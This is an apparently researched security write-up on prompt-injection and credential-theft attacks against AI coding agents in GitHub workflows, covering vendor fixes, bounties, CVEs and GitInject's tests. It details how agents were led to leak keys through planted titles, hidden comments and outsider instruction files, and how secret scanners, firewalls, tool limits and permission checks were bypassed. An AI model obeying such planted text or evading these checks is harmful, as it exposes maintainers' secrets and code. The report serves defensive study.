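Someone with write access gains little from the attack. GitHub takes the workflow file from the pull request under this trigger, so a collaborator could edit the workflow to send out the key without involving the model. Using the title instead would be less conspicuous than changing the workflow file, but it would give them no additional access.

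Pull requests from strangers become dangerous when a project uses `pull_request_target`, which gives workflows triggered by forks access to secrets. Guan acknowledges that GitHub withholds secrets from forks by default and says that some repositories use the riskier setting, but doesn't say how many. VentureBeat's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* (2026) claims that most AI agent integrations need `pull_request_target` to get their secrets. That is true of bots meant to review strangers' forks on public projects, but Anthropic's own example shows that it is not true in general.

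A maintainer who changed only the example's trigger would also have risked a pwn request, because the example checks out the contributor's version of the files.

There is some evidence that outsiders could have attacked a real project. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper co-written by Guan and Zhong, assumes an attacker with no role in the project. It lists liam, an open-source project that used Claude Code Security Review, as open to credential theft through a pull request, and the report earned a bounty. However, the researchers tested a copy of the workflow in a private repository with made-up secrets, and their entry for liam does not distinguish between the two pull-request triggers. This is weaker evidence about outsiders than a test with a fork of the live project would have been.

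In the same paper, Fendley and colleagues collected 112,568 workflows from active repositories and found 4,174 in which an attacker could take over an agent. These workflows used 15 different actions. Their definition also covers cases where the attacker plants the text and a maintainer later starts the agent, so a stranger might not be able to complete all of these attacks alone.

### Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot

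The attack on Google's Gemini CLI Action used an issue rather than a pull request. The agent answered issues, and its prompt included the issue's title, body and comments, along with safety instructions from Google. Guan and the Johns Hopkins researchers added a fake section of "trusted content" after the real material, telling the agent it could share its keys. The agent then posted its Gemini API key in a public comment. A stranger could attempt this wherever the workflow did not check who had written the comment.

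GitHub's Copilot agent writes code rather than reviewing it. It starts work when someone assigns it an issue. GitHub had surrounded it with more protection than the other two agents had, and Guan explains how each layer failed:

- GitHub removed sensitive variables from the environment of the agent's shell. But the processes that had started the shell still had them, and a command in the shell could read them there.
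- GitHub scanned the agent's commits for text that looked like a token. Simple encoding changed how the tokens looked.
- A firewall blocked unknown addresses. It had to allow github.com, where the agent delivers its work.

The agent committed a file with four encoded credentials to its own pull request, where the attacker could download it. A maintainer first had to assign the issue to Copilot, but would have seen only an ordinary request because the instructions were in an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display.

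Guan argues that the cause is architectural, because these agents process strangers' text in the same place where they have powerful tools and production secrets. A conventional program can reject a malformed title, but a malicious title can be well formed, and a review bot is supposed to read it. Microsoft (2026) describes the same pattern across vendors, in which untrusted text goes into the prompt and the surrounding software acts on the model's output.

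Fendley and colleagues tested the defences against an automated attacker that rewrote its text after each failure. They tried nine combinations of action and model, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and allowed ten rounds per attempt. The attacker succeeded against all nine. On average, it needed between 1.0 and 2.3 rounds to get past the model's training and the warnings in the prompt, and between 2.3 and 6.0 rounds to get past the limits on tools and commands as well. Newer models were available by late 2026 and might hold out longer. However, the tool limits do not depend on the model's judgement, and an attacker can get around them by finding a permitted command with the same effect as a forbidden one.

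AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reported in 2026 that text in a software library's files could also lead security-review agents to run code, even with models as recent as Claude Sonnet 5.

### Anthropic's fix and the README's warning

All three vendors accepted the reports and paid bounties, but they changed little about what the agents could do.

| Product | Where the attacker put the text | Bounty | Vendor's response |
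|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | $1,337 | Added safety instructions to the prompt |
| GitHub Copilot agent | Hidden comment in an issue | $500 | Called it a known limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions |

Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), up from an initial 9.3. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical. The score measures how serious an attack would be where it works, not how many projects were exposed, so a flaw can be critical even though GitHub's defaults kept strangers from using it on public projects.

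Anthropic told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", but blocked `ps`, the command that had listed the processes. Guan objects that other commands can read the same information from system files, and argues that Anthropic should have allowed only the tools a review needs. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan says that the attack still works in principle, but had not attempted a full bypass after the fix.

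The objection is convincing even without that test. Fendley and colleagues recovered credentials from system files in their attack on Gemini CLI Action, using only commands that Google had permitted. An agent that is allowed to run every command except `ps` has more ways to do this. Google's change has a similar weakness, since SecurityWeek reports that the Gemini agent kept the same tools.

Maintainers could not easily impose a stricter limit themselves. In July 2026 the README listed settings that included the model, the time limit and the directories to skip, but none that restricted the agent's tools. Anthropic still warned there that the action was "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. It also recommended a GitHub setting that holds workflows from outside contributors until a maintainer approves them.

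This advice is sound but fits the actual risk poorly. On a public project with the example workflow, a run from a fork gets no API key even after approval, so requiring approval adds little to GitHub's existing protection. The README does not mention `pull_request_target`, the trigger that makes a stranger's title dangerous. Approval also depends on the maintainer seeing what the model will read. Fendley and colleagues describe attackers who hide instructions from the maintainer, or replace harmless text after the maintainer checks it but before the agent fetches it.

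Restricting the action to trusted pull requests also makes it much less useful to open-source projects, where code from strangers most needs a security review. *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* (Smith, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic integration, Claude Security, which also looks for vulnerabilities in pull requests and recommends fixes.

### The dispute over CVEs and advisories

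When Guan published, none of the vendors had issued a security advisory or obtained a CVE identifier, which labels an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. Anthropic had paid its bounty five months earlier, in November 2025, and GitHub had paid in March. Lyons asked all three companies for comment and received no reply.

Guan told Lyons that some users were certainly still on a vulnerable version and might never find out. The example in Anthropic's README always fetches the action's latest code, so projects that copied it would have received the `ps` block automatically. But security-conscious maintainers often pin an action to one commit so that nobody can slip malicious code into it later, and those who did would have kept the vulnerable version. They would see a warning in the README only if they reread it. VentureBeat adds that vulnerability scanners had nothing to look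 for, so a company's full scan could miss a critical flaw.

The vendors' position has some merit, although they did not argue it publicly. A CVE entry normally lists the affected versions and the one that fixes the problem. Blocking `ps` did not end prompt injection in this action, and no later version could be guaranteed to end it. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* notes that AI agents have no established framework for disclosing flaws and that the available mitigations are partial. It still rejects this as an excuse, because a stolen token does the same damage however the attacker obtained it.

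Other cases suggest that the CVE system could have handled the flaw. The prompt injection that Amiet found in Qodo Merge received a CVE identifier in 2024. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that Anthropic assigned one, CVE-2026-54316, to a later Claude Code flaw that also began with prompt injection and led to code execution and stolen credentials. Even without an identifier, Anthropic could have published a short advisory telling maintainers to check their trigger, update any pinned copy and replace keys that a stranger's pull request might have exposed.

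## Claude Code Action and Gemini CLI: flaws in access checks and tool limits

Claude Code Security Review did not check who had opened a pull request, and it let the agent run almost any shell command. Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Code Action, by contrast, starts by default only for people who can write to the repository, and it lets maintainers restrict the agent's tools. Google's Gemini CLI also lets maintainers limit the agent to a few commands. In 2026, researchers found ways to bypass each of these safeguards, although they are conventional code around the model and should hold even when a prompt injection succeeds.

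In most of these attacks, the planted text was in an issue (a bug report or request that anyone can post on a public project). The flaws still matter for code review because workflows that use the same action to review pull requests rely on the same checks and limits.

### A permission check that let in every GitHub App

Claude Code Action's documentation stated in October 2025 that GitHub Apps and bots could not start the action by default (Anthropic, *Security*, 2025). But *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a function in the action's code that checked the permissions of human users but approved every GitHub App without checking any.

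This was unsafe because any app can open issues and pull requests on any public repository, even if no maintainer has installed it there. An attacker could register an app, install it on their own repository, and use its token to post on the target project.

The action had two modes, and one of them stopped this. In tag mode, where the agent answers people who mention Claude, the action also confirmed that the account belonged to a human. It had no such check in agent mode, where the workflow gives the agent a fixed task, such as sorting new issues.

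RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, illustrates the consequences with a workflow that sorted issues in Anthropic's Claude Code repository. Text in an issue imitated an error message, and the agent followed the supposed fix. It read its environment variables and wrote them into the issue, where anyone could see them.

The most valuable variables were credentials for proving the workflow's identity. GitHub can give a running workflow a signed statement identifying the workflow and its repository, using the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard. Claude Code Action sends this statement to Anthropic's server and receives an installation token for the Claude GitHub App. An attacker with the variables could make the same exchange and use the token to write to the project's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

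A maintainer could easily overlook the job's access to the app's token, because the default workflow for tag mode gives the GITHUB_TOKEN only read access to the code. The workflow also lets the job request an identity token, which it can exchange for the app's much stronger token. According to the change note for Anthropic's documentation, Anthropic had requested permission for the app to edit workflow files for planned features, but the app did not yet use it. CodeRabbit's app had lacked that permission.

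Anthropic ran a similar workflow in Claude Code Action's own repository, so an attacker could have added malicious code to the action. Projects that had pinned the action would not have fetched the new code, so RyotaK's claim that this would have compromised every repository using the action is slightly too broad.

An app could have opened a pull request instead of an issue. Workflows that review every new pull request generally give the agent a fixed task too, so they run in agent mode and had the same gap. As with the planted title, such a pull request would have put the project's secrets at risk only if the workflow ran on `pull_request_target`.

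RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026. Four days later Anthropic added the check for a human account to agent mode.

### Settings that admit strangers and bots

Maintainers can also set Claude Code Action to accept users without write access. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues accepted all users, because most bug reports come from outsiders. The documentation called the setting a significant risk and recommended it only for workflows with very few permissions, such as one that can only write to issues.

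RyotaK found that even this permission was enough for a two-stage attack. The action published a summary of the agent's work on a public page, and a planted instruction could get the agent to include the GITHUB_TOKEN in it. The attacker could use the token to edit other people's issues. If a maintainer then posted an issue that mentioned Claude, the attacker could change the text before the agent fetched it. The action would have approved the maintainer, but the agent would have read the attacker's text and could have leaked the credentials for the Claude app's token. The attacker would have had little time, because the GITHUB_TOKEN expires when its job ends.

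Many projects had copied the example, and attackers exploited variants of the misconfiguration before RyotaK published on 1 June. Anthropic changed the action several times between February and April, as RyotaK kept finding ways around the fixes. The action stopped publishing the summary by default and began to ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow started. Anthropic also restricted what the agent could pass to GitHub's command-line tool and removed credentials from the environment of programs the agent launches. RyotaK considers the reported flaws fixed as of version 1.0.94. Anthropic rated them 7.8 out of 10 and paid $4,800.

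RyotaK still advises against admitting users without write access, even in a workflow that seems to have no way to send data out. RyotaK bases this advice on long experience with Claude Code, and by June had reported about 50 ways to bypass its permission system and run commands.

The rule about late edits also turned out to have a gap. A maintainer can start the action by labeling an issue. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* explains that version 1.0.185 checked the permissions of the person who had started the run, but took the cut-off time for comments from the newest use of the same label, whoever had applied it. Someone who could label issues but not change code could therefore reapply the label and move the cut-off, so that the agent would read comments written after the maintainer's decision. CodeAnt AI gives the vendor's rating as 7.5. A stranger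 could not have done this, because GitHub lets only people with a role in the project apply labels.

Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex Action both have a setting that admits bots, for maintainers who want the agent to respond to automated pull requests. Wiz found that the actions recognised these bots only by name and did not check whether they had any permissions on the repository. If a project admitted all bots, an attacker could use any newly created app. If it admitted a particular app whose name was unregistered or had become free again, the attacker could register an app under that name.

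An attacker could also use a genuine bot to get past the access check. Many projects allow runs triggered by Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating a project's dependencies. An outsider can get Dependabot to act on a pull request by commenting on it, and GitHub then records Dependabot as the account behind the event. In Wiz's test, Claude Code Action refused a run started by a researcher but accepted the next one because it appeared to come from Dependabot. This bypass applies directly to review workflows because attackers can use it on their own pull requests.

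OpenAI responded by letting maintainers name the bots they want to admit and by no longer treating Dependabot as trusted. Anthropic clarified in its documentation that bots on the list do not need write access, but a maintainer who admits Dependabot is still exposed to the same attack. Even so, both actions check who starts them, which few others do.

### The file-reading tool and the agent's own credentials

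On 5 June 2026, Microsoft reported a flaw in Claude Code Action that arose because removing credentials from the programs an agent launches does not remove them from the agent itself.

When a workflow admits users without write access, the action automatically removes credentials from the environment of the agent's shell commands, so an injected command that prints the environment should not reveal them. These commands can also run in a sandbox. But the agent's file-reading tool runs inside the agent's own process, which holds the model's API key. This tool could open the system file that lists the process's environment variables, so it returned the key that Anthropic had hidden from the shell.

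Microsoft confirmed this in a lab workflow, which it opened to users without write access to make sure the protection was active. Its researchers presented the request as a compliance check, which kept the model from refusing to reveal credentials. They also had it alter the key before printing it, which evaded GitHub's secret scanner, as simple encoding had in the attack on Copilot. Depending on the workflow, an attacker could have collected the key from a comment, a web request or the run's log.

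The same text would work in an issue, a comment or a pull request's description. The flaw is a particular problem for code review because the agent needs to read files. A maintainer can forbid shell commands and still get a useful review, but an agent that can't open the surrounding source code can judge little beyond the changed lines.

An attacker would have needed some skill to find the flaw. Microsoft's researchers first gave an AI model a working shell on the runner and let it search automatically for an hour, but it did not find the flaw. They succeeded only after they gave the model the action's code and the software underneath it, and directed its analysis themselves. Outsiders could have done the same, since Anthropic publishes the action's code.

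Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128. The file-reading tool now blocks access to some sensitive system files. The key remains in the agent's process, so the protection depends on whether Anthropic found every file that exposes it and every tool that can read those files.

### Configuration files in a pull request

A pull request was the most direct way to attack a flaw in Gemini CLI. When a developer runs the program interactively, it loads a folder's settings only if the developer has marked the folder as trusted. In a workflow, where there is nobody to ask, earlier versions trusted the folder automatically, even if it contained files from a stranger's pull request.

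Google's advisory of 24 April 2026, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), warns that environment variables set in the repository's `.gemini` folder could lead to code execution, for example in workflows that review outsiders' pull requests. Elad Meged of Novee Security found the flaw. According to a Novee report quoted by The Hacker News (2026), the attacker's commands ran on the host before Gemini CLI had started its sandbox. Like the attack on CodeRabbit through RuboCop's configuration file, this one did not require manipulating a model.

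Google rated the advisory 10.0, the highest possible severity, and Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists it as CVE-2026-12537. But an attacker could steal a project's secrets only if its workflow loaded the pull request's files in a job with access to those secrets, as in a pwn request.

The fix is in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and in version 0.1.22 of Google's action. When Gemini CLI runs in a workflow, it now ignores a folder's settings until the maintainer declares the folder trusted. The action normally fetches the latest Gemini CLI, so most projects received the fix automatically, but maintainers who had specified an older version had to update it themselves.

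The change made the default safer but stopped some legitimate workflows from loading their own settings. Google tells maintainers to fix this by setting a variable that marks the folder as trusted. If a workflow handles material from strangers, Google tells them to follow its security guidance before setting the variable. A maintainer who skips the guidance and sets the variable just to get a broken workflow running again brings back the old behaviour.

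Claude Code Action had a very similar flaw. A `.mcp.json` file can list tool servers, which are programs that give the agent extra abilities, and the settings for starting them. OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) describes how the action checked out the pull request's files, read the list from them and enabled every server on it. An outsider could add such a file to a pull request and run code on the runner as soon as a maintainer asked Claude to look at the change, or immediately if the workflow started automatically.

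Here the write-permission check did not protect against the outsider's files, because it tested the maintainer who started the action, and the maintainer passed. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), versions of the action from 1.0.74 onward replace `.mcp.json` and the `.claude` settings folder with the copies from the project's own branch before the agent starts. Unlike Google's remedy, this needs no decision from the maintainer. The flaw let an attacker's code run next to a project's secrets. The advisory rates it 5.3, while Google rated a flaw with a very similar result 10.0. The two companies used different versions of the scoring system and made different assumptions about the attacker, so the scores are a poor guide to which product was more dangerous.

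### Gemini CLI's list of permitted commands

Google's advisory also covers a failure in tool limits. Gemini CLI's "yolo" mode lets the agent use its tools without asking for approval. Workflows need a mode like this because nobody is present to approve each step. In this mode, Gemini CLI ignored the maintainer's list of permitted commands, so an agent allowed only a text-printing command could run any command.

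*My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how Pillar Security, a security company, found this through workflows that sorted issues in Google's repositories. On draco, a live Google project, Pillar's researchers opened an issue that got the agent to publish its Gemini API key and the workflow's OIDC credentials. They blanked the issue immediately and reported the flaw on 16 April.

They then worked out what an attacker could do to Gemini CLI's own repository, where Aikido had attacked a similar workflow the year before. Google had deliberately kept the GITHUB_TOKEN out of the agent's environment, but the checkout action had left a copy on disk, and an agent with unrestricted commands could read it and send it out. The token could not change code, but it could start another workflow that had permission to do so, and whoever started that workflow could choose its branch. An attacker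 could point it at a branch in their own fork and capture the workflow's stronger token. The attacker could then use that token to push code to the main branch of Gemini CLI, which many developers install.

Pillar tested this sequence in copies of the two workflows, after weakening the system prompt, the standing instructions that Google had given the agent. The test therefore shows that a successful injection would have given an attacker control of the repository, but not how easy the injection would have been there. The leak from draco makes it likely that a determined attacker would have succeeded, since the two projects used the same kind of workflow. Lisichkin found the vulnerable workflow in at least eight other Google repositories.

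Version 0.39.1 made Gemini CLI apply the restrictions in yolo mode as well. *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that this fix worked only for lists under the current name of the setting. Gemini CLI silently ignored lists under an older name, so yolo mode again allowed everything. Google's own issue-sorting workflow used the old name.

Lisichkin discovered this by accident. Lisichkin believed that the agent could only read files and print text, and so tried to get it to copy a credential file into the run's log. One field in the file was over 3,000 characters long, and the model stopped copying it correctly after about 900. The testing software then told the agent to run a Python program, and the program ran even though the list should have prevented it.

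The failed attempt suggests that a working list makes some attacks harder. It would protect an ordinary API key less well, because such a key is far shorter than the 900 characters the model reproduced.

With unrestricted commands, an attacker could have sent out the whole file and logged in to the Google Cloud project behind the workflow. The account had permission to impersonate other accounts in the project, including one that could edit most of its contents. Google said the project was a sandbox used only for sorting Gemini CLI issues. But the excessive permission came from a setup script that Google offered to all users of the action, so other organisations may have given it to accounts in more important projects. Pillar reported the problem on 11 June and saw the first fixes on 17 June. Google corrected the script, tightened the tool limits and stopped the agent from reading the credential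 file. Organisations that had run the old script would still need to check the permissions it created.

### Novee's tests on the vendors' own repositories

At the Black Hat conference on 5 August 2026, Meged presented attacks on Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's agents in a talk that Straiker, another security company, lists as "Trusted Enough to Run". *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested each agent on its vendor's own repository in the default configuration, so that the vendors could not blame careless users. However, RyotaK found that Anthropic's issue-sorting workflow had admitted everyone, which is not the action's default. A project that kept the action's default was probably safer than Anthropic's own repository.

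Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, describes a single malicious issue as the starting point. Against Claude Code, Meged found three flaws in succession, each after Anthropic had patched the one before:

- Claude Code put shell commands through 23 checks for hidden instructions. The checks treated one option of a `git` command as harmless text, but `git` interpreted it as the location of a program and ran it.
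- Anthropic then took away the agent's shell access. Meged extracted secrets through reading operations that Claude Code approved automatically.
- The last flaw was in the tool for fetching web pages. Claude Code had approved the whole of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, so the agent could request an attacker's files there without permission.

An attacker could make the agent leak a secret through web requests that contained no stolen text. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the official record of the flaw, Hugging Face counts a request for certain files as a download. The agent could encode the secret in its choice of files, and the attacker could then read it from the public download counts. A maintainer who had removed every tool for writing or posting might reasonably have thought that the agent could not send anything out.

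OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.2.54 up to but not including 2.1.163, and rates the flaw 6.0 (medium). Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* dates Anthropic's advisory to 13 June. The CVE covers only the leak through Hugging Face, not the earlier code execution. The official record noted no known exploitation when MITRE published it in June. The record also states that an attacker must first get untrusted text in front of Claude, which is a real obstacle on a developer's laptop but not when a bot reviews strangers' pull requests.

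Witts reports that Google had removed secrets from the environment of the commands Gemini CLI runs, but that the commands could still read them from the parent process, as in the attack on Copilot. Witts links Google's 10.0 rating to Meged's work, while Lisichkin links it to Pillar's. Google's advisory credits both researchers and gives the two flaws a single score.

The attack on OpenAI's Codex used a workflow that looked for duplicate issues in two passes, both in the same folder. A malicious issue could get the first agent to write AGENTS.md, a file that Codex loads as guidance from the project's owner. The second agent, which had more privileges, then followed the file. A sandbox that confines an agent to its working folder does not prevent this, since the attack needs only a file in that folder. OpenAI separated the passes into isolated jobs and documented AGENTS.md as untrusted input.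 Underhill reports that the researchers warned that other organisations' workflows may still have the flaw if they pass a folder from one agent to another. A review workflow could do this if one agent examined a pull request and another wrote the fixes.

Meged advised companies to "read the defaults, not the documentation". RyotaK's case supports this, because Anthropic's documentation said that apps could not start the action, even though the code then allowed it. But few maintainers have the time or skill to read an action's source code, so most have to rely on the vendor's description.

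SC Media reports that Novee found configurations similar to the vulnerable ones in over 100 public repositories. That is few compared with the tens of thousands of workflow files that reference Claude Code Action. Not all of the repositories Novee found were necessarily exploitable, and the count excludes private repositories.

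## GitInject: instruction files added by a pull request

In Meged's attack on Codex, one agent wrote an AGENTS.md file and another followed it as if it were guidance from the project's owner. An outsider can also add such a file directly in a pull request. Isbarov and colleagues tested this with GitInject, a program that attacks real GitHub workflows in test repositories. Several models refused a request in a pull request's description but carried it out when it came in an instruction file.

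### How an outsider's file becomes the owner's guidance

Maintainers write instruction files to tell agents how to work on a project, for example which style to follow. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* recommends using CLAUDE.md for review criteria and project rules. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md in the main folder of 6,006 of 22,854 popular, active repositories (26.3%).

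The agent looks for these files by name. Codex searches the project's folders for AGENTS.md, and Gemini CLI loads GEMINI.md as trusted project memory. Claude Code Action instructs the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. All three load the file before starting on the pull request.

The attack follows from this order of events:

1. An outsider adds an instruction file to a fork, or edits the existing one, and opens a pull request.
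2. The workflow starts, and the checkout step copies the proposed version of the project to the runner, including the outsider's file.
3. The agent starts in that folder and loads the file as the owner's guidance.
4. The agent reads the description and the changed lines as material to review.

By the last step, the agent's instructions include the outsider's text, although nobody has merged or approved anything. The model cannot reliably detect this because the software around it presents the file exactly as it would one written by the owner.

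An instruction file doesn't start a program, unlike the settings files that caused the flaws in Gemini CLI and Claude Code Action. A maintainer could therefore follow GitHub's rule never to execute a fork's code and still be exposed. Vendors can't simply make agents distrust instruction files. Isbarov and colleagues point out that agents need some way to learn a project's real conventions, and that the file would be useless if agents were free to ignore them.

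### What the `pull_request` trigger prevents

The usual defence is to use `pull_request` instead of `pull_request_target`. But this makes it easier for an outsider's instruction file to reach the agent, because the checkout step then copies the outsider's changes by default.

Isbarov and colleagues argue that `pull_request` is therefore a weak defence against corrupted reviews and theft of the GITHUB_TOKEN. GitHub still withholds stored secrets from forks under that trigger, so the researchers had to run Google's workflow under `pull_request_target` to steal its Gemini API key. Google's documentation includes that option with a security warning. The researchers ran the Claude and Codex reviews under `pull_request`.

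On public projects, however, `pull_request` limits what a pull request from a fork can expose. GitHub withholds stored secrets from these runs, including the Anthropic and OpenAI keys, which is why Anthropic's example review runs on public repositories only for pull requests from branches of the same repository. A stolen GITHUB_TOKEN would be read-only.

The Claude and Codex results therefore show what an agent does once it has a key and an outsider's file. The outsider's pull request would first have to reach an agent that has a key. This can happen, for example, when the project fetches forks under `pull_request_target`, a maintainer asks the bot to look at the pull request, or a private project sends its secrets to forks.

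In *We cannot simulate AI security research*, an essay from July 2026, the GitInject team discusses how common such set-ups are. The team argues that most workflows don't start automatically for outsiders and that "almost nobody" changes this, but gives no count. RyotaK had found many projects using a copy of Anthropic's issue-sorting workflow, which allowed any user, so "almost nobody" is probably too strong for agents in general, though it may be more accurate for review bots.

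### Eleven attacks on real workflows

For each run, GitInject creates a public repository and adds a workflow, some source files and any secrets the workflow needs. It then triggers an event, such as a new pull request containing the attack, and GitHub runs the workflow on a real runner. When the job ends, GitInject collects the logs, checks the outcome and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository and paid for the model use.

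The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows from four providers. Anthropic's two workflows reviewed pull requests and sorted issues. The other three used OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and Cline, an open-source coding agent. All five were the vendors' published examples, and the researchers changed only the trigger of Google's workflow.

Six of the attacks used instruction files, with one credential theft and one corrupted review each for Claude, Codex and Gemini. The other five used the text of a pull request or issue. Some attacks did not apply to some workflows, which left 23 combinations of attack and workflow to test. The researchers ran each combination five times with every model they had chosen for it. The attack worked against at least one model in 15 of the 23 combinations.

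GitInject judged most attacks by facts it could check on GitHub, such as whether a token had appeared in a comment. Planted instructions cannot influence these checks. A corrupted review leaves no similar evidence, so Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged those cases, and the researchers read every verdict. The manual check was sensible because the same model had followed planted instruction files in the experiment.

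The instruction files also made reviewers overlook a planted security flaw, which Claude had reported in a comparison run without the file.

Two of the attacks through ordinary text had effects that the earlier cases did not. In one, the Cline workflow, which answered anyone who mentioned the agent in a comment, posted a list of the owner's private repositories. It was running on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model. The other attack ran up the project's bill. The researchers filled a pull request's description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and got the model to write the longest answer its settings allowed. Each such pull request cost the owner $1.11, or $0.32 if the model refused. The amounts are small, but the attacker pays nothing. The attack worked on all four agents, including one running Claude Opus 4.7, which resisted everything else the researchers tried on it. The text only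 had to keep the model working, so it contained no obviously suspicious request for the model to refuse.

### The same request in a description and in an instruction file

The table shows how many attacks succeeded against each model. It leaves out the attack on the bill and the tests of Cline.

| Model | Successful attacks in pull-request or issue text | Successful attacks in instruction files |
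|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview resisted all four attacks in ordinary text, but both attacks in instruction files succeeded against them. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both kinds of attack.

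Some of the text attacks had other aims, so these totals alone don't prove that the file made the difference. Isbarov and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of attacks that used the same model, workflow and request, with the request in the instruction file in one and in the description in the other. Each of the seven models that had followed an instruction file had two such pairs. In ten of the fourteen pairs, the request worked in the instruction file and failed in the description. In the other four, two of which were with GPT-4o mini, it worked in both places.

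The clearest example is the theft of the Gemini API key, which required the agent to recover the key from the parent process, as in Meged's attack. All three Gemini models refused to do this in all five runs when the instruction was in the pull request description, but did it every time when the instruction was in GEMINI.md.

To check whether the results depended on specific wording, the researchers had another model write ten paraphrases of each of two requests. They tried each paraphrase on Claude Sonnet 4.5, once as a CLAUDE.md file and once as a description. The attack worked with all twenty files and none of the descriptions.

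GitInject's comparison suggests that an attacker who can supply an instruction file needs much less skill than one limited to ordinary text. It doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 is safe against ordinary text, because the paraphrases all kept the same basic approach. Fendley and colleagues' automated attacker changed its approach and got past the same model.

Choosing a better model may not solve the problem. The two models that resisted everything in the table were the newest tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed both files. Isbarov and colleagues did not investigate whether the resistance came from greater ability, training or the system prompt. With only two file attacks per model, they don't claim a trend.

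*Poisoned Skills* (2026) supports the view that the choice of model matters a great deal. It tested malicious instructions in the Markdown files that configure agents, though the aim was to jailbreak the agents rather than to attack a code review. The instructions raised the average attack success rate from 0.5% to 45%, and the rate reached 68.9% for one model. The most vulnerable model was about five times as susceptible as the least vulnerable.

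All three companies have released newer models since GitInject's tests. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 attacks collected from GitHub against some of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. Those attacks were in the titles and bodies of issues and pull requests, where most of the models in GitInject's tests already resisted attacks. The replays don't show how the newer models treat an instruction file added by an outsider.

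### The token that the checkout step leaves behind

The checkout action leaves a copy of the GITHUB_TOKEN on disk, where an agent can easily find it and leak it. Before version 6, the action wrote the token to the repository's Git settings in an encoding that anyone can reverse. According to *Checkout v6*, the action now stores the token outside the project's folder, in a separate file in the runner's temporary folder. An agent allowed to read the temporary folder can still reach it.

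*We cannot simulate AI security research* describes how the researchers stole the token. They first asked the agent for the environment variable that normally holds it, but the sandbox had removed that variable. Next they had the agent decode the copy on disk and send it to another website, but a firewall blocked the connection. Finally, they had the agent post the decoded token as a comment on the same repository, which the firewall allowed.

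In the Codex workflow, GPT-4o mini leaked the token in response to instructions in the pull request's description alone. GPT-5 leaked it only when the instructions were in AGENTS.md, and GPT-5.4 refused in both cases.

Google's workflow already used the one-line setting that turns off token storage in the checkout action, but the Gemini agent still found a copy of the token in the runner's temporary folder. Another step may have left it there. The setting doesn't protect the Gemini API key, because the checkout action never handles that key.

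GitInject presents the harm a thief could do with these credentials as fairly limited, partly because the GITHUB_TOKEN is so restricted. It also reports that OpenAI detected and blocked leaked OpenAI keys within a short time, which makes their theft less serious, but it doesn't report the same for Anthropic's or Google's keys. Amiet's attack on Qodo Merge succeeded despite the GITHUB_TOKEN's short life.

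### Why simulated tests missed the attacks

Researchers often test agents in simulations, which are quicker and cheaper than real workflows. When an agent issues a command, the simulation returns a prepared answer instead of running it. Isbarov and colleagues rebuilt their attacks in three simulated benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, and compared the results with those on GitHub.

The researchers wrote ten tasks and combined them with five models and two jobs (reviewing a pull request and repairing a failed CI run). Of the 100 combinations, 69 worked in all three benchmarks and had a matching result from GitHub. The attack succeeded on GitHub in 14 of these and failed in the other 55. AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 successes.

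These misses came from the simulation rather than the model. Six of the ten tasks depended on something found only on a real runner, such as the token left by the checkout step or a CLAUDE.md file loaded as the owner's guidance. When the agent looked for the token, the simulated command line returned nothing, so the benchmark recorded a failed attack even if the model would have disclosed it.

Simulations can also raise false alarms. Two tasks succeeded in the benchmarks but could not work on GitHub because the sandbox removed the variable or the firewall blocked the connection.

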